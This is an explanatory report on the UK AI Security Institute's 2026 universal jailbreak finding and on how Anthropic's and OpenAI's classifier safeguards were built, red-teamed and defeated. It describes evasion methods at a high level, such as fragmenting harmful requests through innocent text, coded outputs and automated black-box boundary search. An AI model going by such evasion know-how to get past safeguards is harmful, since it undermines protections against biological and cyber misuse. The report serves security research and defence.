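# The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak finding of February 2026

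## What a universal jailbreak is and how AI companies guard against it

On 17 February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, announced an automated method for defeating the screening systems that AI companies place around their models to prevent dangerous use. AISI tested the method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), on the systems guarding Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. In the announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, AISI reported a universal jailbreak against each system.

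A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards should block. It is usually just text, so anyone who has it can paste it in without breaking into the company's computers. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, including ones it was not built for, though companies and governments differ on exactly what counts as universal. Safeguards are all the measures used to stop a model from being misused, from training the model to banning accounts.

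### Refusals and classifiers

One safeguard is to train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Developers show it examples of such requests paired with refusals, and adjust it until it declines similar requests even in unfamiliar wording. This covers a wide range of topics and needs no additional systems once the model is running. But the same model must also be helpful, so it is trained to follow instructions, play roles and work with whatever context the user supplies. A jailbreak exploits those tendencies to make a harmful request seem acceptable.

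A classifier is a separate AI system that blocks text it flags as harmful. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the model's reply. Because neither has to hold a conversation, a company can train a classifier on one narrow subject and retrain it when a new attack appears, without changing the main model. Anthropic trains its version, Constitutional Classifiers, on examples it generates from written rules about allowed and forbidden content.

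Companies use refusals and classifiers together so that an attacker has to get past both. In the BPJ work, AISI's researchers got past the models' own refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and AISI notes that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. Classifiers therefore provide most of the protection against a determined attacker on the topics they cover. On other topics, the trained refusal may be the only safeguard.

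In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, reported little sign that models become harder to jailbreak as they become more intelligent. Davies recalled that people used to expect improvement, since a more intelligent model might recognise when someone is trying to trick it. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, contestants attacked many models, and those with higher scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, resisted slightly better. Davies called GPQA a flawed measure of capability, but the effect was small compared with the gains companies had made by spending money and effort on classifiers and on extra training against attacks.

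Classifiers also flag some harmless requests, which are called false positives. If a company handles 100 million harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will block 100,000 legitimate requests daily, many of them probably from students and scientists whose work is closest to the forbidden subject. A more lenient classifier would block fewer of these requests but let more harmful ones through. This is one reason to aim classifiers at a few dangerous subjects and rely on refusals for the rest.

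### Why universality matters

A single bad answer usually gives an attacker very little. Coaxing a chatbot into an insult, or into one paragraph of forbidden chemistry, embarrasses the company, but someone who wanted to cause serious harm would need help through a long process, with follow-up questions whenever something went wrong. Davies says a universal jailbreak enables harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model, and works as a recipe to "consistently get out harmful, accurate information".

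Suppose a project requires answers to 200 questions, and each answer needs its own jailbreak, which takes half a day to find. The attacker faces 100 days of work, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker does the half-day of work once, and the other 199 questions take almost no extra work. The attacker can also give the text to someone with no skill at jailbreaking.

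Consistency also matters because a novice who can ask freely can request explanations and check one answer against another. With a single lucky answer, the novice would have no good way to tell whether it was right. A universal jailbreak removes the barrier that the company was counting on, but it is not equivalent to a weapon, because it releases only what the model knows and the attacker still has to act on it in the physical world or on somebody's network.

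### What an attacker can see

Most people who attack a commercial AI model have only black-box access, meaning they can send requests and see the responses but cannot look inside the system. They get even less information from a classifier. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the technical paper behind AISI's announcement, each request reveals a single bit, which is whether the classifier flagged it.

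Limiting the information available to attackers is a defence. An attacker who sees only "blocked" cannot tell whether an attempt nearly worked. Researchers had published automated attacks before 2026, but many needed more information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, or a calculation, based on the model's internal workings, of how a small change in wording would alter the result. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports that, before BPJ, the few reported successes against Constitutional Classifiers came from attacks that people found or helped to find. Companies could therefore hope that breaking the best classifiers would continue to require scarce human skill, but an automated black-box method threatens that hope.

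These limits work only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who downloads them can modify the model to remove its guardrails. Davies reported much less progress in protecting models released this way. The February finding concerns models to which the company controls access, so it can check every request with a classifier.

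Companies look for weaknesses in these systems before hostile attackers do, through red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission. AISI's red team poses as an attacker, develops jailbreaks and passes them to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described one such exercise from the spring of 2026, in which the team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

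In a bug bounty, the company opens the same work to outsiders and pays people who report weaknesses. Anthropic's programme sets a standard for what counts as a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic confirmed to AISI that BPJ would have met it. With either practice, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a long run of failures shows only that those people did not find one with the time and methods they had.

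### Why biological and cyber misuse get the most protection

The strength of a model's safeguards depends heavily on what the user asks about. Davies said the red team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful topics. He
 said attack time is a rough measure because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Still, a thirtyfold gap on the same model is hard to attribute to noise. Davies attributed it to companies deliberately investing in blocking a small set of misuse requests.

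The same gap explains why public reports about jailbreaks seem to contradict each other. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's safety tests, may make the model look robust, and within days somebody can post a screenshot of it producing something vile. Both can be accurate, because the screenshot often concerns a subject the company has put far less effort into.

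Companies concentrate on biology because the worst outcome is so severe and because governments take the threat seriously. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites a warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, that rogue actors are interested in using AI for biological weapons, reconnaissance and methods of attack. In October 2026 the government announced £165 million for defences against biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

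With hacking, the concern is more about the speed and volume of attacks than a single catastrophe. The New York Times reported AISI's finding that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that by 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told a parliamentary committee that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined.

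Cyber misuse is also hard to screen for because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which the government used advanced AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its own systems. A classifier that blocked every request to look for security holes would also have blocked that work.

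### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced its creation in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note on Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. AISI says its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after release, works with companies on their security, advises ministers and officials, and funds outside research.

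The AI Security Institute's website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham merged with the Department for Business and Trade in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). The institute says it has a budget of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million, compared with roughly $10 million in 2026 for its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million.

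This is a lot of money for a public body of its kind, but it does not buy access to unreleased models. That access depends on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, Paul Sandle of Reuters reported in August 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that AISI sees almost every advanced model from Western companies before release. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim for each model. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had provided their latest systems, Narayan answered that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested.

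It is a little unclear how much access AISI has to the companies' work. The AI Security Institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both accounts may be right if companies share more about their safeguards than about their training methods. Whittaker describes joint work on safeguards in 2025 in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered for this work, and developers provided deep access to their systems.

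Voluntary access can also stop. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days and argues that AISI can no longer take it for granted. On 12 October the Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models.

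AISI cannot block a release, whatever it finds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states that AISI is not a regulator, and lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety. Voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from AISI's. When AISI broke the two classifier systems, it could tell Anthropic and OpenAI, help them with repairs and publish what it had learned, but it could not order either company to change anything.

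The government has since sought stronger powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, describes a clause that ministers proposed in October 2026 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies, require them to test their models, and sanction those that refuse. The bill had not become law by 30 November. On that day, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

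## The classifiers that had resisted attack, 2025 to January 2026

Many people had tried to break these classifiers before AISI did, often at the companies' invitation. Anthropic published its design in January 2025 and a successor that needed less compute a year later, both times including results from attackers it had paid. OpenAI described its system in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Some attackers got through, but a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers typically took a skilled person a day or more of work.

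### From written rules to a working classifier

Anthropic's classifiers are based on a list of rules in ordinary English, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list forbids help with acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and permits explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Anthropic's blog post of the same title (2025) gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Without the permitted categories, a classifier would tend to flag anything that sounded like chemistry.

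A classifier needs a great many labelled examples to learn from. Anthropic generates them with a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude that was trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse. This model writes requests in every category on the list, followed by harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic then makes more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and adds harmless text from contractors. When a new danger appears, the company edits the rules and generates new examples.

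In the 2025 design, the input and output classifiers were each a language model retrained solely for classification. The output classifier had the harder task because users saw the answer a few words at a time, so it had to judge the answer before it was complete. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate rose above a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

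Each training example has one label for the whole text, and the output classifier learns to predict that label from the first token, then from the first two, and so on. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually switch to scoring each stretch of text by the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where one high estimate is enough to end the answer.

### Where to set the threshold

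A classifier produces a number, and the company decides how high that number must be before it blocks anything. Suppose that in one day a model receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and that its classifier scores each from 0 to 1. With invented but plausible figures, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 1,000,000 |
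|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 300 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 stops 19 more harmful requests but blocks 19,700 more harmless ones. At 0.5, the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.2% of harmless ones. But harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by ten thousand to one, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct, and a company that banned every user after one flag would mostly ban innocent people.

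A better classifier can catch more jailbreaks and produce fewer false positives, while moving the threshold improves one at the other's expense. Sharma and colleagues set a limit on false positives for the version they meant to be practical, then tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within that limit. On one set of real multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most half a percentage point.

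### The prototype

The first version that Anthropic opened to outside attack had no such limit. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product. Anthropic wanted to learn whether classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks, however much traffic they refused.

Anthropic ran the test as a two-month bug bounty. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The usual description, "over 3,000 hours", comes from the low end of that range.

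An automated grader checked each answer for technical details that a helpful-only model usually supplied for the same question. The rubric score was the share of those details that the grader found. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an average helpful-only answer.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Some of the higher scores also overstated the attackers' success, because several attackers had softened the question until it was nearly harmless or had drawn out very long answers that happened to pick up rubric points. But participants were paid for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to try for more.

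One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak because an error in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the bug would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

They also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different sets of defences. The helpful-only model successfully answered about 16% of them. The figure was probably this low because so many prompts had changed the question. Refusal training reduced the rate only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

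Sharma and colleagues argued that even an imperfect defence could hinder a long project. In an illustrative model, they assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, which gives a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers at all ten. As they acknowledge, the calculation treats the steps as independent, an assumption that fails for a universal jailbreak because the same attack works across many questions.

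### The version for everyday use

Anthropic then tried to remove the drawbacks without losing the protection. It expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. It also narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. It tested the new version without human participants, by generating 10,000 jailbreak prompts, largely from combinations of known techniques, and running them against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers.

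The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, so part of the reduction in false positives had come from covering a narrower subject.

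A success rate like 4.4%, measured with a fixed list of prompts, is limited evidence of how well a system would resist attackers who adapt. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. One success is not a universal jailbreak, however, and no single technique in the test got answers to all ten target questions. The list contained only attacks that Anthropic had thought of, so the company needed people again to find others.

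### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers that screened for chemical weapons content. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Of the 13,960 people who tried, Anthropic counted 339 who got past at least the first question, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

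The classifiers resisted attack for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another's jailbreak was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and worked on the last one only when the participant supplied parts of the answer. The other two used methods that did not qualify as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

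The February test used different classifiers, questions and rules from the earlier bug bounty, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. The bug bounty's prototype also had the advantage of refusing nearly half of all requests. The two results are sometimes confused, but the February result was not a later defeat of the same system.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Their methods did not transfer easily from one question to another. Even after seven successes, the eighth answer took at least three more hours. On seven of the eight questions, their answers also contained less than an unguarded model would have given. On the sixth, they averaged 6.0 rubric points against 9.6. Anthropic took this as a sign that jailbreaks damage a model's abilities, but also noted that participants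 may simply have moved on as soon as an answer passed.

Two conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants could see from the automatic grader when an answer was good enough, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Someone trying to make a weapon would instead have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have fixed them as attacks appeared.

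Classifiers can be repaired quickly. In one experiment, Anthropic had a model write variations on jailbreaks from the first half of its red-teaming data and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of jailbreaks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The threshold problem arose here too, as false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

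Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. The classifiers blocked what Anthropic called "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". The company warned that they might be weaker than the ones in the challenge because they were smaller and had to meet a stricter limit on false positives. It predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

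### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking input and output separately. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through innocent material, or have the model answer in coded language that made sense only next to the request. A classifier that saw only one side of the conversation could miss either disguise. These disguises also made the model less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, respectively. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find a disguise that reduced accuracy less.

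Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that produced it. To compare systems, they counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The exchange classifier had about half as many per attempt as the old pair. Participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions despite the old pair, after an average of 27 hours each, and one that did so despite the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

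Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Because the small classifier does not refuse anything itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users. In tests, it passed on about a tenth of the traffic.

The final system replaces the small classifier with something cheaper still. As a language model produces each token, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

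*z = w · a + b*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A higher *z* means the exchange is more likely to be harmful, according to the probe. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

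Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences even if only one later turns harmful. If the probe were trained to predict the final label from that shared opening, it would learn to rate harmless text as 50% suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's score was highest, so that it could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from triggering a flag.

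When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's internal activity should be much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final wording.

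In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges, and the system flagged five. The table compares the system with its predecessors, using measurements from Cunningham and colleagues.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
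|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. How much it reduces refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate in the original study, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The drop from that rate is about a third.

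The evidence that the new system was stronger is more limited than the last row of the table suggests. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with even half the normal detail. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. But at the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions since the earlier rounds. The new system was probably stronger than the old one, and it was certainly no easier to break in this test, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate how much stronger it was.

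### OpenAI's biological safeguards for GPT-5

OpenAI adopted a similar two-stage structure. In June 2025, it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to be able to give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, and that it would screen all use of its leading models for suspicious biology. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards in place by August. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could give this kind of help, but it applied the safeguards to the model's reasoning versions as a precaution.

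The first protection is the model's own training. OpenAI trained it to refuse any request for help with weaponisation and to give only general answers on dual-use topics, such as modifying a virus, which can help make either a vaccine or a weapon. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the trained model gave an acceptable response 92.1% of the time without any other protection, compared with 82.9% for its predecessor, o3.

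OpenAI's system uses a fast classifier to decide whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second model reasons about where the content falls in OpenAI's written taxonomy of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it. Unlike Anthropic's probe, which looks for signs of harm, OpenAI's first stage checks only the subject. An innocent biology student therefore triggers the more compute-intensive second check every time, but an attacker who openly discusses biology cannot avoid it.

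OpenAI published two figures for each stage. Recall is the share of relevant conversations that the system catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The biology classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor scored 83.8% and 64.7% on a deliberately hard set of examples, some of which had fooled an earlier version, so it missed about one dangerous case in six and about one in three of its flags was wrong. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch more dangerous material even if that meant blocking some safe uses. It ran these tests for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, which used the same monitoring models, and did not repeat them for GPT-5.

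OpenAI also had several groups attack GPT-5:

- Nineteen people with doctorates in biology worked for ten days, about 380 hours in total, and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.
- Participants on Gray Swan's red-teaming platform submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI examined 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have stopped 58, while the other two were grading errors.
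- FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 80 hours and found a possible way past the monitoring system, but one that made the answers substantially worse.

Most of these people had expertise in either jailbreaking or biology, but not both. OpenAI had explained in June that experienced jailbreakers often cannot tell whether a biological answer is dangerous, and that biologists often do not know how to attack a model. Checking afterwards what the monitor would have blocked is also weaker evidence than a direct attack on the monitor, because an attacker who keeps getting blocked will try something else. AISI, which had inside information about the monitor's design, found one jailbreak that passed every layer, and OpenAI said it was patching that jailbreak.

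OpenAI accepted in the system card that somebody might find an unknown universal jailbreak after release. It argued that this would be difficult, that it would ban people who kept trying, and that it could fix any jailbreak that became public. Weeks after the release, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that could get the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions without triggering the monitoring.

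### What could reasonably be believed in January 2026

Readers of these documents would have known that the classifiers could be broken, but they could reasonably believe that universal jailbreaks had become rare and hard to develop. The published jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers had taken skilled people roughly 27 to 100 hours, and many of the resulting answers were worse than the model's normal work. Anthropic noted in its May 2025 safeguards report that, before classifiers, anyone could go online and find a working universal jailbreak for most models.

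In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, although more than 100 people a month had been working on its bug bounty, which by then paid up to $45,000. This was considerably better than Anthropic had allowed for, which was a jailbreak being available on 10 to 20% of days. The company added that it might have missed jailbreaks traded in private forums. It had also been slower than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks reported through the bounty and by outside testers, and the most recent was still unfixed.

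Fixing vulnerabilities makes red-teaming results harder to interpret. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's safeguards for that earlier product, points out that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities red-teamers found, so it is unclear how hard the next one is to find. It also says bans would probably not stop a determined user, who could open another account. The uncertainty about fixes also applies to Anthropic, which had changed its classifiers repeatedly since May. Each new version needed its own tests, because the hours spent testing earlier versions could not simply be carried over.

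Almost all of this evidence came from human attackers, and the companies measured difficulty mainly in hours of skilled labour. Some participants used language models to help them, and Anthropic ran large sets of machine-generated prompts, but those prompts were a fixed list that was not adapted to the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues mention an exception in a footnote, saying that experts working outside the bounty had used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, the immediate predecessor of Constitutional Classifiers++.

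## What the UK institute had found before February 2026

AISI had been testing advanced models since November 2023, and its results were less reassuring than the companies' own. By the end of 2025, its red team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, although some systems took far more work than others. AISI had made little of this public. It explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It usually left the models' names out of the results it did publish.

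### The starting point in 2024

AISI published its first jailbreak results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. Its researchers built one attack for each of four publicly available models. They tuned each attack on a small set of harmful questions, then tested it on separate ones to check that it worked beyond the examples used to tune it.

The attacks were basic and needed only the access any customer has. When the researchers tried each question five times, every model complied at least once on almost every question. One model answered up to 28% of AISI's private set of harmful questions without any attack.

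A jailbreak is less dangerous if it makes the model's answers wrong, so AISI also tested accuracy. It had no answer key for the harmful questions, so it asked harmless questions on similar subjects with and without the attack. Accuracy did not fall substantially.

AISI and its American counterpart later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the results revealed significant shortcomings in the model's safeguards. In February 2025, AISI drew on both rounds of testing to recommend how developers should evaluate their own safeguards.

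### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025 AISI published a broader account, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. Its main finding on safeguards came from comparing two leading models released six months apart. An expert red-teamer searched each model for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, because the red-teamer could use a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI reported this as about 40 times as long.

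AISI measured how long it took to find an attack that made the model comply with a high proportion of requests it had been trained to refuse. The two attacks performed about equally well, so the red team had not settled for a worse jailbreak on one of the models. AISI said its universal jailbreaks in general produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But it cautioned that compliance, which this comparison measured, does not show whether an answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

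AISI credited the improvement to new safety training, real-time monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and companies working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. A UK government press release of 18 December, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called it a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

The figure comes from one pair of models, although that wording suggests a general trend. AISI did not name the models or say whether the same company made both. Companies differed widely at any one time. In his December 2025 talk, Davies said the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. If the first model came from a company with weak safeguards and the second from a company with strong ones, part of the 40-fold difference was not due to progress over those six months.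 AISI noted that progress could look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and types of misuse were measured.

### What an hour of expert time measures

Hours of expert time are an easily understood measure of how much work an attacker has to do, which matters to defenders. But the measure is rough, and Davies said his team was working on better ones.

The time taken to jailbreak a model is an imperfect measure of its safeguards because it depends on what other people have already published. The 10-minute figure leaves out the hours somebody else spent finding the weakness. If the text of the seven-hour jailbreak leaked, it too would take only minutes to use until the company fixed the weakness.

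AISI's red-teamers are specialists, and companies have often given them information that outsiders lack. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours. But seven hours is only one working day, and Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report said the biological and chemical projects that worried the company most would take weeks or months. Anthropic also calculated that its top bug-bounty reward at the time, $26,000, came to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. At that rate, seven hours of expert work would cost about $3,600, which would not deter a well-funded group.

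A single number also doesn't show how the attacker's progress was spread over time. Suppose two systems each yield a universal jailbreak after seven hours, but the attacker gets answers to half the harmful requests in the first hour on one system and gets none until the end on the other. Both would be recorded as seven hours, although the first system is clearly less safe.

In May 2025, AISI had described a fuller method in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many harmful requests they have got the model to fulfil after a given amount of time. The developer then adjusts the curves for safeguards it tested separately, such as account bans. AISI proposed feeding the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the added difficulty would discourage misuse in the real world. This estimate is closer to what a government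 wants to know, but it requires assumptions about how malicious people behave, which are much harder to test than a jailbreak.

Expert hours also exclude work done by a computer. An automated attack could run overnight with almost no human labour and still send a huge number of requests. The time a person spent on it would be a poor measure of its cost, or of how many chances the company had to notice it.

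### Engineering effort or smarter models

AISI's figures also help to answer whether models become safer because companies work on their safeguards or because the models themselves become smarter. The three comparisons of attack time differ in how well they separate these explanations:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, on different subjects | About 10 minutes (other misuse) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | The subject and its safeguards |
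| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | The company, the model and its safeguards |
| Two leading models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | The model, its safeguards and possibly the company |

The first comparison is the most informative because the model was equally smart in both tests, so its intelligence cannot explain the gap. Davies credited the extra safeguards, though the subject tested may also have contributed. AISI pointed out that misuse is easier to block without inconveniencing other people when the subject has few legitimate uses. Even within one type of misuse, it found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

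The comparison between companies supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because the models were different. AISI said the gap usually depended on how much a company had invested in its defences and which products it chose to protect with them. The 40-fold comparison is the weakest evidence on this question because the later model may well have been smarter as well as better defended, and the figure alone cannot separate the two effects.

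AISI tested the link with intelligence more directly using data from its competition with Gray Swan. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people took part between 8 March and 6 April 2025. They made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, built on 22 models, to break their rules in simulated jobs, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

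AISI compared each model's resistance to a selection of these attacks with its score on GPQA, the science test, and found an R² of 0.097. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another can account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Differences in GPQA scores therefore account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

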